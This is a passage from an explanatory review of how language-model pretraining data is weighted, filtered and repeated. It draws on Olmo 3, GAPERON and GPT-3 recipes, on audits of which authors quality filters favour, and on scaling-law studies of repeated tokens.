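By 2025, some developers were using optimisation to set the weights. *Olmo 3* reports token counts for the cleaned pool of text and for the mix drawn from it. The exposures and ratios below follow from those counts.

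| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | Training mix (billion tokens) | Mixture weight | Exposure | Web tokens that one token was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.55 | 1 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 6.9% | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 | 152 | 2.6% | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Research preprints | 21 | 51 | 0.9% | 2.4 | 4.3 |
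| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.04% | 0.68 | 1.2 |

GPT-3 weighted a Wikipedia token 7.7 times as heavily as a web token. That ratio was 3 in The Pile, 2.2 in LLaMA and 1.2 in this recipe, whose training run did not cover all of Wikipedia. The ratio for code rose instead, from 0.58 in LLaMA to 5.4 here.

These comparisons are rough because the developers measured their web text at different stages of processing. LLaMA's web pages had already passed a quality filter, whereas the Olmo 3 pool still includes many pages that its developers later dropped. If they dropped 40% of the web text, as in their example, the remaining text had an average exposure of about 0.92, and a Wikipedia token counted for less than a remaining web token.

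The developers sorted the web pages into 24 topics, such as politics, health and religion. They set the topic weights with a method called Olmix, which the section on learned mixtures explains. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to test questions, and used those measurements to find the mixture with the best predicted results. The chosen mixture gave far more weight to science, mathematics, technology and software development. In larger test models, it improved the average result but worsened results on 13 of 54 tasks. When the developers emphasised general questions, mathematics or coding in the tests, they got different mixtures, so the choice of tests partly determines which writers gain weight.

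The topic weights don't determine which pages to use within a topic. Developers usually choose pages with a flat filter. To get 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion, for example, they use the best-scoring quarter once. The Olmo 3 developers got better results by using several copies of the top 5% and fewer other pages, a technique they call quality-aware upsampling.

For the full run, they ranked the pages in each topic by quality score and divided them into 20 bands of 5% each. A separate curve for each topic then set the number of copies for every band. Each curve's average height had to equal the number of tokens wanted from the topic divided by the number available, and no band could appear more than seven times. In their published example, the bottom 40% of pages get zero copies and the top 5% get seven.

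Suppose a topic with such a curve must supply exactly as many tokens as its pool contains. The top 5% of the text then makes up 35% of the training tokens on that topic, and the next 55% makes up the other 65%, at an average of about 1.2 copies. Two people who write equally long pages about gardening could differ sevenfold in their share of the training text, nearly the gap between Wikipedia and web text in GPT-3. A table of sources doesn't show this difference because it lists both people's pages as "web pages".

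A classifier produces the quality scores. The developers trained it on examples of good text that were mostly synthetic instruction data, explanations from a Reddit forum, and conversations with chatbots, including logs of real people using ChatGPT. The bad examples were a sample of web pages. A high score therefore means roughly that a page resembles a helpful answer to a question. The selected pages average about 1,430 tokens, compared with 840 in the pool.

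The developers note that heavily copied documents tend to be better, so they could have used the number of copies as a signal of quality. They deleted the copies anyway so that they could choose what to repeat. As a result, repetition depended on one classifier's output instead of on copying by the many site owners who valued a document or the spammers who posted it repeatedly.

### Weights that change during the run

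Many developers now change the mixture as training proceeds, so one list of weights no longer describes the recipe. If stage t processes B_t tokens and gives domain k the weight w_kt, then

author's share = Σ_t (B_t / B) × Σ_k w_kt × n_ak / N_k

In words, the share over the run is the average of the shares in each stage, weighted by the length of the stage.

*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open French-English models trained on up to six successive mixtures. The schedule for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, is below. The learning rate sets how far each batch of text moves the model's parameters.

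| Tokens processed (trillion) | Mixture | Learning rate, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | Filtered web pages and other high-quality text | 1, then 1/3 |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The same, with under 2% instruction-like text | 1/3, then 1/10 |
| 2.8 to 2.9 | Fewer web pages; more code, mathematics and synthetic text | 1/10 |
| 2.9 to 3.0 | Two alternative endings, both with practice questions from benchmarks, one with about 20% instruction-like text | 1/10 |

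Web pages made up 70 to 80% of the early mixtures and less of the later ones. Instruction-like text made up 20% of the mixture only for the last 100 billion tokens, which comes to 20 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the run.

The mixtures also favoured French, as the project intended. After deduplication, Godey and colleagues had 822 billion tokens of French web text and about 4.8 trillion of English. French made up 24 to 39% of the training text and English 54 to 65%, so a French token counted roughly two to four times as much as an English one. (This is approximate, because the percentages include sources other than web pages.)

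A mistake in the same project shows how much the order of the text can matter. Godey and colleagues repeated some widely copied documents to restore part of their weight. The loss was then about 0.3 lower than they expected, because the copies of each document were placed one after another in the training data and a model can easily predict a text it has just processed. The affected authors' text appeared as often as the recipe intended, but the model probably learned less from these repeats than it would have from spaced ones. Godey and colleagues then changed the shuffling.

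### Whether late text counts for more

The formula for mixtures that change during training treats early and late tokens alike, but their influence may well differ. Late text has less training after it that could overwrite its effects, but the learning rate is usually lower by then, so each token changes the model less.

The Olmo 3 developers advise saving small, valuable sources for a later stage, called midtraining, because such sources may have little effect when spread over trillions of tokens. Their midtraining stage has 100 billion tokens, about 1.6% of the total. To choose its contents, they ran short tests in which they continued training a model on 10 billion tokens, typically half from a candidate source and half from the web. One set of mathematical texts raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 38 points.

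That gain is large for so little text, but it doesn't show that adding the text late in training caused it. The developers had designed the text to raise GSM8K scores, and they measured the gain against the model before the extra training, so some of it may come from further training of any kind. For multiple-choice questions, they made a fairer comparison with a second model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text instead. In that comparison, 5 billion tokens of quiz questions based on Reddit discussions added about 3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

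Godey and colleagues found that raising instruction-like text to 20% of the mixture at the end of training didn't significantly improve test results. Training on the benchmarks' own test questions made the models competitive, even on some benchmarks that weren't in the added data, but moderately reduced the quality of their writing. Even when test questions made up as much as 75% of the late mixture, the models only moderately outperformed comparable open models.

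Neither project ran the comparison that would settle the question, which is to train on the same text early in one run and late in another, with the same number of passes. The evidence does indicate that a late stage can change specific skills quickly when its text closely matches the test, so an author's share over the whole run may understate their influence if their writing is concentrated at the end.

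By the developers' own labels, about 57% of Olmo 3's midtraining text is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote or rewrote it. GPT-4o mini wrote the quiz questions from Reddit posts and comments. Another model wrote reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, and these supplied 3 billion tokens, more than the 2.5 billion that Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied in pretraining. Counting only original wording would therefore miss much of Wikipedia's contribution, although its editors didn't write a good deal of the text derived from their articles.

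*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on open models for Portuguese, lists the proportion of each language at every stage of training.

### How permission sets weights to zero

Text can get a weight of zero because of its licence as well as its quality. Touvron and colleagues kept code only if it came with one of three permissive licences, so programmers who had chosen any other licence had no weight in that source. They were less strict about books and included Books3, which Gao and colleagues say comes from a copy of the contents of a private file-sharing site. Books in the combined collection got 2.2 passes on average, whether or not their authors had given permission.

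The crawler that collected academic PDFs for Olmo 3 follows websites' rules for crawlers and doesn't bypass paywalls. A paper available only behind a paywall therefore gets zero passes from this source, while papers in the pool averaged 0.83.

The makers of the Common Pile accepted only public-domain and openly licensed text, so most living novelists, journalists and bloggers got zero weight, regardless of the quality of their writing. Test results affected only the weights of the remaining sources.

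With six passes, the makers' target maximum, a source of 10 billion tokens supplies 60 billion of the 1 trillion tokens in their training run, or 6%. The section on repetition experiments covers how useful the extra passes are.

Excluding some authors raises the shares of the others. Out-of-copyright writers get more of the weight for books, without having agreed to anything, because most modern authors are left out. Anyone who publishes under an open licence also gets a larger share. A permission rule respects the wishes of authors who want to stay out, but it makes the training text less like what people currently write and read.

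### What outsiders can know about closed models

In 2020, OpenAI published the weight it gave each source in GPT-3's training data, and Meta did the same for the first LLaMA in February 2023. Five months later, the model card in *Llama 2* (2023) described the pretraining text as 2 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, with no breakdown by source. Low scores in the 2025 transparency index show that such omissions have become common.

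The summary required by the EU can't fill this gap because it leaves out the mixture weights. Even if a developer published the exact size of every source, readers could still get the ranking backwards. In GPT-3's training mix, WebText2 had a weight of 22% and Books2 had 8%, even though Books2 was nearly three times as large, with 55 billion tokens to WebText2's 19 billion.

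## Corpus audits: who wrote the favoured text and whose pages are removed

Published recipes give weights to sources such as "books" or "web pages", and corpora rarely record anything about the people who wrote the text. Researchers who want to know whose writing gains weight have therefore linked text to authors through school postcodes, "about me" pages on websites, dialect grammar and the spelling of common words. Most of their audits concern quality filters.

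### A quality filter as an extreme weight

In the recipes above, a favoured source's tokens counted up to eight times as much as web tokens. A filter can produce much larger differences. If it has a cutoff, every page below the cutoff gets an exposure of zero. Other filters sample pages by score. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to give each page from Common Crawl a score s between 0 and 1, and then kept the page with probability

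(2 − s)^−9

A page with a score of 1 always stayed in. A page with a score of 0.5 had a 2.6% chance of staying in, and a page with a score of 0 had a 1 in 512 chance, so each page in effect had its own mixture weight.

Filters also discard most of the web. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that an attempt to reproduce the filtering rules of RefinedWeb, a well-known web corpus, kept 13% of the tokens. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, contains 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), and FineWeb had already gone through several filters. If the web's mixture weight and the training budget stay the same, each page kept in FineWeb-Edu appears in training about 11.5 times as often as it would with all of FineWeb.

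Audits usually report the percentage of each group's pages that a filter removes, but a group's share of the filtered corpus depends on the percentage kept. A filter that removes 20% of one group's text and 10% of another's keeps 80% and 90%, which lowers the first group's share relative to the second's by 11%. A filter that removes 98% and 96% has a smaller gap in removal rates, but it keeps 2% and 4%, which cuts the first group's relative share in half.

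### Who writes the favoured sources

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, surveys active editors every two years. It ran its 2024 survey in March and April (*Community Insights*). In the latest published results, 80% of editors identified as male, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, and editors could choose more than one category (Wiki Education, *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives*, 2025). In the United States, 16 to 18% were women. The share of women has changed slowly. It was 13% in the preceding survey (Wiki Education, *Diversifying Wikipedia’s U.S. editors*, 2023) and 9% in an earlier survey of over 5,000 editors (Price, *Now Available*, 2011). The Foundation sent out its next survey on 16 April 2026, and in June the task page for *Community Insights 2026* still listed the analysis as pending.

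These percentages may be somewhat inaccurate. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, found a more balanced gender ratio in a separate survey of readers and contributors, though it used raw responses without adjusting for language. Surveys also measure women's share of the people who responded, which can differ from their share of the text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, cite research showing that a relatively small number of editors write most of the encyclopedia. If the gender ratio among those editors is different, women's share of the text could be well above or below 14%.

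Much less is known about book authors. BookCorpus, which Google used to train its early language model BERT, consists of 7,185 self-published novels. In a preliminary analysis of Books3, the book collection in The Pile and LLaMA's training data, Gururangan and colleagues found that the most common authors were American and British, especially writers of romance, mysteries and children's books. They also cite a 2020 study in which Black people made up 5% of the American publishing industry's workforce. This is only indirect evidence about authors, and it has little bearing on BookCorpus, whose authors published their own work.

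The Reddit users who select pages by linking to them are a different group from the people who write those pages. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29, but the pages they linked to came largely from professional newsrooms. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training corpus, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, with about 1.5% each. Racial minorities made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff.

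Spelling gives a rough idea of where authors learned to write. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British variants and measured how often each corpus used the American one.

| Corpus | American spelling | American vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 87% | 75% |
| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77% | 68% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75% | 67% |
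| Wikipedia | 73% | 61% |

All four lean American, but Wikipedia does so slightly less than the web. Upsampling Wikipedia should make a web corpus a little less American, while upsampling BookCorpus would make it more American. The lower figure for Wikipedia needn't mean that Britons wrote more of it, because schools in India, Nigeria and Australia also teach British conventions and newspapers there follow them.

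### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

Gururangan and colleagues wanted to know whose writing GPT-3's filter would keep. To compare similar texts by people in different circumstances, they collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 from the websites of 1,410 US high school newspapers.

They then rebuilt the filter from its published description. The replica is a simple classifier that looks at words and short phrases. For good examples, they gave it 80 million words each from Wikipedia, Books3 and OpenWebText, and for bad ones, 240 million words of ordinary Common Crawl. It told the two classes apart with 91.7% accuracy on new text. They averaged its scores over each newspaper's articles and, for the 968 schools with usable data, fitted this regression:

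score = 0.076 − 0.069 R + 0.059 D + 0.010 log₂ H + 0.006 log₂ N − 0.007 log₂ T + 0.015 (public) + 0.013 (magnet) + 0.033 (charter)

R is the rural fraction of the county's population, D is the fraction of adults in the postcode with a university degree, H is the median home value in dollars, N is the number of students, and T is the number of students per teacher. Each of the last three terms applies only to schools of the type it names. The coefficients for T, magnet schools and charter schools aren't statistically significant.

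Schools scored higher if they were urban, large, public, and in places with expensive homes and many graduates. Each association is small when the others are held constant. A score one percentage point higher goes with any one of these differences: an urban share of the population 14 points higher, a graduate share 17 points higher, homes worth twice as much, or roughly four times as many students.

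The differences add up, however. Take two public schools with 16 students per teacher. One is in a fully rural county, with 250 students, homes worth $100,000 and degrees for 15% of adults. The other is in a city, with 2,000 students, homes worth $800,000 and degrees for 60%. The regression predicts average scores of about 0.22 and 0.36. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, an article with the first score has a 0.55% chance of being kept and one with the second about 1.2%. The city student's article would get about twice the exposure. (This assumes that the replica's scores mean the same as the original's, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.)

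Location still explains only a small part of the scores, since the whole regression accounts for 14% of the variation between schools. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, subject mattered much more. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The demographic data describe neighbourhoods rather than individual students, so they can't show whether richer students within a school write the articles that score well.

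Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the filter rewards better writing by comparing its scores with three other standards of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. In 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did. Among winners of the Pulitzer Prize, non-fiction scored well and poetry and plays scored poorly. These results make it hard to argue that rural newspapers' lower scores reflect less accuracy or skill. The filter may still suit its purpose, since none of the three standards measures how useful a text is for training.

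### What website owners write about themselves

Student newspapers are a small part of the web. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl that had a page describing their owner. They paired each description with one other page from the same site and ran filters on that second page.

The researchers took their facts about authors from the descriptions. They classed a site as an individual's if the web address contained "about-me" or "bio", and as an organisation's if it contained "about-us". For ambiguous addresses, they used a classifier that relied on clues such as pronouns and the number of names. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. The researchers also labelled 1,000 sentences by hand to train a model to recognise statements of occupations and other roles, such as "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother".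 The model found at least one role for 78% of individuals. They used another program to identify place names and assigned each site to the country its description mentioned most often, which worked for 63% of sites.

Lucy and colleagues tested six quality filters and four programs that detect whether a page is in English. They simulated two cutoffs for most of the filters because developers use different ones. The strict cutoff keeps only the best-scoring 10% of pages, and the lenient one removes only the worst-scoring 10%. If a filter affected every role equally, every percentage in this table would be 10%.

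| Examples of good text | Role kept most often under the strict cutoff | Role removed most often under the lenient cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia, using a classifier | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |
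| Wikipedia, using perplexity | Law clerks, 30% | Jewellery designers, 17% |

The favoured pages tend to resemble the text that the developers chose as examples. News pages score well if the examples include news, and software pages score well if the examples come from Reddit links. The method also matters. The last two filters in the table both use Wikipedia as their model of good text, but their rankings of topics were only weakly correlated.

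Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored lower on all five of these filters. The relationship was statistically significant but small, and topic had a stronger effect on scores than most other characteristics. Home inspectors' pages may score low mainly because they are about houses, but houses are what home inspectors know about, so the filters still disfavour their expertise. Using more of an occupation's specialist vocabulary raised a page's score if the occupation was already favoured, but left the score unchanged or lowered it if the occupation was among the lowest-scoring.

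The sixth quality filter, a set of rules from the model Gopher about length, repetition and symbols, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Lucy and colleagues had predicted that organisations would do better, since they can pay editors. Nearly all the filters still favoured individuals when pages on the same topic were compared. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. If every site counts equally, the Gopher rules raise individuals' share of the corpus only slightly, from 25.2% to 25.9%.

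Geography mattered most for the language filters. The filter CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. It removed only 5.2% of all pages in this test, so the loss of share was smaller than the ratio suggests. For instance, if it removed 4% of Northern European pages, it would have removed 9.6% of East Asian ones, and East Asian authors' share would have fallen by about 6% relative to that of Northern Europeans.

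The scores were low both because the programs sometimes misclassified English text full of foreign names as another language and because some pages did contain two languages, such as an English page with a Chinese translation below. Even when Lucy and colleagues compared pages on the same topics, sites from Asia scored lowest on every language filter. They found no significant relationship between a country's gross domestic product and its sites' scores, so national wealth did not explain the low scores.

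### Dialect and newer filters

By 2024, many developers had stopped using Wikipedia as their standard for good text. *GneissWeb* describes how FineWeb-Edu's makers had the language model Llama 3 rate pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the ratings. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), the makers of DCLM, another large corpus, used instruction data and Reddit explanations as their examples of good text. Olmo 3's developers did much the same. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on academic tests, while those trained on DCLM did better on some tests of common sense.

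The main audit of such filters concerns African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammar ("he be driving" means that he drives habitually). In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find documents in this variety in 12 corpora. These documents made up 0.03% of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu. Since FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, the educational filter kept them at about a thirtieth of the average rate.

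Older word-list filters had a similar but weaker effect. C4's developers removed every page containing a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. Based on counts from Deas and colleagues, this deleted about 8% of all documents and 37% of documents in African American Language.

They then ran 16 filters on about 235,000 web documents in African American Language and the same number in the variety associated with White Americans. Thirteen filters gave lower average scores to the African American Language documents. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising given who edits Wikipedia. A lower average score doesn't determine how many documents a filter removes, because that also depends on the cutoff.

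A document's text is weak evidence of who wrote it. Native speakers who read a sample from C4 found features of the variety in fewer than half of the documents the classifier had selected. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Of the texts in the filtered version of C4 that did have the features, the readers judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-made, and some came from companies imitating the style on social media. Some of what the filters removed was therefore spam or caricature, and keeping more of it would not have given Black authors a larger share.

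Developers often adapt English filters for other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that classifiers derived from English ones performed as well as classifiers built for several languages from the start, without favouring English. But their scores shifted for languages absent from their training. A developer who applied one cutoff to all languages could therefore remove too much text in one language and too little in another, even if the classifier ranked the text within each language well.

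### People mentioned and people pictured

Some audits measure which people a text is about, and their results are easily mistaken for evidence about authors. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined four filters for hateful, toxic or sexual text, using sentences from Common Crawl that at least one of the filters had flagged. In this sample, C4's word list flagged 61% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs showed the opposite pattern for these last two groups, at 3.5% for transgender people and 5.7% for cisgender people.

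Because every sentence in the sample had already triggered some filter, these rates can't show how often the list removes sentences about women from ordinary text. A difference could also arise because other filters flagged more of the sentences about men. The rates also don't identify who wrote the sentences, since one about a transgender woman may come from her own blog or from a hostile columnist. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, which suggests that the filters delete a lot of harmless writing, whoever wrote it.

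These harm filters probably change authors' shares of the training text less than quality filters do. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), the same word list removed 1 to 4.2% of the mentions of named entities, such as people and places, while filters based on similarity to good documents removed 11.2 to 44.6%.

Deduplication can also change which people appear in a corpus. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this on captioned images from the web. SemDeDup groups images with similar meaning, such as photographs of nurses at work, and keeps one from each set of close matches. Slyman and colleagues used it to remove half of about 375 million image-caption pairs. They trained one model on the full collection and another on the remaining half, then tested how well each recognised people in 52 roles, mostly occupations.

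Overall accuracy hardly changed, but some gaps between groups widened and others narrowed. The average gap in recognition between masculine-looking and feminine-looking people rose from 10.4 to 11.3 percentage points, and the largest gap for any role rose from 30.3 to 34.6. For lighter and darker skin, the average gap grew from 10.0 to 11.2 points, while the largest shrank slightly. Gaps between age groups narrowed. In a separate test of image searches, gender imbalance increased, and the results for race depended on the measure.

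Slyman and colleagues then changed the rule for choosing which image to keep. Their version, FairDeDup, picks the image that best matches whichever group has been least represented so far, based on descriptions such as a person's age, gender and skin tone. This cut the largest gender gap to 29.8 points, below its level with the full data, but widened the average gap between young and middle-aged people from 6.3 to 7.5. These findings concern image-text models and the people in the pictures rather than the photographers. They make it plausible that choosing which similar text document to keep also affects more than which website gets the credit, particularly if developers deduplicate by meaning rather than by wording.

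### From one filter to a whole pipeline

Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, and Gururangan and colleagues tested only one. Developers use several in a row, and the combined effect depends on whether the filters remove the same pages. Suppose that a language filter and a quality filter each remove 30% of one group's pages and 10% of another's. If both remove the same pages, the groups keep 70% and 90%, so the first group's page count falls by 22% relative to the second's. If the filters act independently, the groups keep 49% and 81%, and the relative fall is 40%. Quality-aware upsampling, as in Olmo 3, could then enlarge or reverse that loss.

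The counts of dialect and spelling in finished corpora come closer to measuring a whole pipeline, because they reflect deduplication and every earlier filter. But they don't identify authors, and they leave out the mixture weights and repeats of a particular training run. No published audit appears to have followed a set of authors from the raw web to their final share of the training tokens. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a broad review, still relies on the school newspaper study and AboutMe for its account of whom quality filters exclude.

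Such an audit looks feasible with an open corpus like Olmo 3's. Researchers could look up the pages of the websites in AboutMe, both in the original crawl and in the final training mix, and count the tokens in every copy.

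## Repetition experiments: what an extra pass over the same text is worth

Each pass over an author's text adds equally to that author's share, but a model learns less from the tenth pass than from the first. To measure how much extra passes help, researchers train many small models on the same text a different number of times and compare their loss on text kept out of training. Some also report test scores. None of these experiments measures whose views a model expresses, so they show only how repetition affects prediction.

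### The first measurements

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained each of their models on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were fresh and the other 10% came from repeating a sample of the same text. Repeating a large sample a few times did little damage, as did repeating a tiny sample a huge number of times. Repetition between these extremes did much more damage. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted held-out text almost as badly as a 340-million-parameter model trained without repeated data.

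The damage peaked when the loss on the repeated text approached zero, meaning that the model had nearly memorised it. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising the text used up much of the model's capacity. They also tested copying, a basic skill for a language model, by measuring the loss on a paragraph of *Harry Potter* that appeared eleven times in a row. When repeats made up 3% of training tokens, at the worst repeat count, models copied as poorly as normal models a third of their size, although their overall loss was only as bad as that of a model about 15% smaller. They warned developers of large models to be careful about overfitting favoured sources such as Wikipedia and books.

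In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied what happens when a run repeats its whole corpus. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, summarise the result: about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, meaningful gains continued to about 16, and they ended at about 40. The formula that came out of this work converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

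effective data = U × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of passes, and r₁ is a constant that researchers fit to their experiments. The first pass counts in full. Each further pass counts nearly in full while r is small compared with r₁, but the total can never exceed U × (1 + r₁). Suppose r₁ is 15, which roughly fits the results above. Four passes then count as much as 3.7U tokens of fresh text, 16 passes as much as 10.5U, and 40 passes as much as 14.9U, with a ceiling of 16U.

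### The value of a repeated token

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats without assuming a curve of this shape. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on web text, some making one pass over various amounts of fresh text and others making up to 16 passes over a smaller amount. They define

value of a repeated token = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

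where D is the number of tokens processed, repeats included, and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in one pass. For example, take a run that makes four passes over 1 billion tokens and ends with the same loss as a single pass over 3.4 billion. Its 3 billion repeated tokens did the work of 2.4 billion fresh ones, so each was worth 0.8 of a fresh token.

A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one at every training budget they tried. Raising exposure from one to two is therefore close to doubling the amount of text. Later passes add less, and they lose value faster when the training run is short for the size of the model. The average value of the repeats falls to one half at about

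2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes

where N is the number of parameters, so D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, a standard reference point for spending a fixed amount of computing well, this gives 5.5 passes. At 300 it gives 10.6. (The values that Chai and Xiong measured were slightly lower, at four to five and about ten.) After 5.5 passes, the 4.5 repeats are worth 2.25 fresh passes, so the text has done the work of 3.3 times as much fresh text. After 10.6 passes it has done the work of 5.8 times as much. The last pass is worth less than one half, because one half is the average over all the repeats.

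Many current models train on far more text than this. GAPERON's smallest model processed about 2,000 tokens per parameter, for which the formula gives nearly 17 passes. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the model is far outside the range that Chai and Xiong tested.

Their results also expose a flaw in the saturating formula, under which an extra pass can be useless but never harmful. Of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss on new text of the same kind, despite many more passes.

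The spacing of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong processed each block of text several times in a row instead of returning to it on a later pass, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Under their fitted law, replacing fresh text with four well-spaced passes raises the loss by only about 0.01 at 20 tokens per parameter. GAPERON's software mistakenly placed copied documents one after another, and these results support the suspicion that the model learned less from those copies than their token count implied.

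Spreading repeats over more documents also helped slightly. One pair of runs used equal amounts of distinct text. In the first run, half of the training tokens came from documents seen twice. In the second, a third came from documents seen four times, and the loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher. Repeating a few favoured authors many times therefore raises loss slightly more than repeating many authors fewer times.

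### A scarce source in a large mixture

Developers seldom repeat a whole corpus, but they often upsample a small source. Sedova and colleagues studied this kind of upsampling in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. They mixed limited amounts of German, French, Swahili, mathematics, Wikipedia articles or scientific papers with general text that never repeated. The best number of passes over the scarce source grew with the training budget and reached 15 to 20, while the usual advice for a whole corpus is about four.

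The two figures differ because the runs mix different amounts of new text with the repeated text. If a run repeats its whole corpus, every step after the first pass uses text the model has already processed, and memorisation becomes an increasingly easy way to reduce the loss. If only the German text is repeated and it makes up 2% of the mixture, the other 98% is still new text, which keeps improving the model's general abilities and limits memorisation.

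Sedova and colleagues therefore apply the saturating formula only to the scarce source:

effective data = (1 − h) × B + τ × U × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

Here h is the source's mixture weight, B is the training budget, and r is the source's exposure. The constant τ is the number of general-text tokens that improve prediction of the scarce source as much as one fresh token from it. The predicted loss on the source is a term that falls as effective data grows, plus a penalty proportional to h.

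We can apply this to the invented corpus from the first section, in which a 5-billion-token encyclopedia makes up 3% of a 1,000-billion-token run. For the table, we assume r₁ is 15, treat all the other text as fresh, and ignore the penalty.

| Mixture weight | Exposure | Encyclopedia tokens processed (billion) | Effective encyclopedia tokens (billion) | τ needed for the last doubling to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
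| 3% | 6 | 30 | 26 | |
| 6% | 12 | 60 | 44 | 1.7 |
| 12% | 24 | 120 | 64 | 3.0 |
| 24% | 48 | 240 | 77 | 9.3 |

The contributors' share doubles from each row to the next. The first doubling increases the effective amount of encyclopedia text by 67%, and the last by only 20%. From the first row to the last, their share grows eightfold, but the effective amount of their text grows less than threefold.

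Raising the encyclopedia's share from 3% to 6% also replaces 30 billion tokens of other writers' text with about 18 billion effective tokens of encyclopedia. That improves predictions of encyclopedia articles only if each effective token helps at least 1.7 times as much as a token of other text. In the last row, it would have to help more than nine times as much.

These numbers depend heavily on r₁. If r₁ were 5, the first doubling would add 31% rather than 67%. In published recipes, the model sees favoured sources three to seven times. At an r₁ of 15, those exposures keep at least 85% of their nominal value, so extra share at that level mostly turns into extra usable text.

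The formula is useful but far from exact. Sedova and colleagues fitted it to the first half of their training runs and used it to predict the losses in the second half. The predictions were good for German and less good for text sorted by quality. Following the formula's recommended weights wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens, compared with using the best mixture every time. Following a formula that counted repeats as fresh text wasted 88%.

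### Who pays for the extra passes

The German experiments show the trade-off between groups of writers. When more German text was available, the best mixtures for German also gave it more weight. As the supply rose from 50 million to 1 billion tokens, the 539-million-parameter model's average score rose from 38.8% to 42.6% on German tests and fell from 51.3% to 48.6% on the English versions.

In another set of runs, Wikipedia and scientific papers were both scarce. Weighting the two sources by size gave the papers, the larger source, a bigger share than equal weights did. With 500 million tokens of Wikipedia and 2.5 billion of papers, switching from equal to proportional weights lowered the loss on papers by 0.12 and raised it on Wikipedia by only 0.03. Wikipedia's contributors gave up a good deal of their share, but the model became only slightly worse at predicting their kind of writing,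 presumably because the passes removed were late ones.

A developer who wants more good text can either repeat the best-scoring pages, as in Olmo 3, or include lower-scoring pages by more people. Sedova and colleagues compared these options using small amounts of filtered text. When the top 1% of pages contained only 26 million tokens, a run of 30 billion tokens did much better with pages from the 90th to the 99th percentile, reaching a loss of 2.33 instead of 2.80. Even at the lowest weight they tried, 10%, the top pages would have needed more than 100 passes. With ten times as much text in each band, the runs needed little heavy repetition, and pages from the 95th to the 99th percentile did best throughout. Favouring a narrow group of writers therefore does little harm until the group is so small that the run has to repeat their text dozens of times.

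### Why the best number of passes varies

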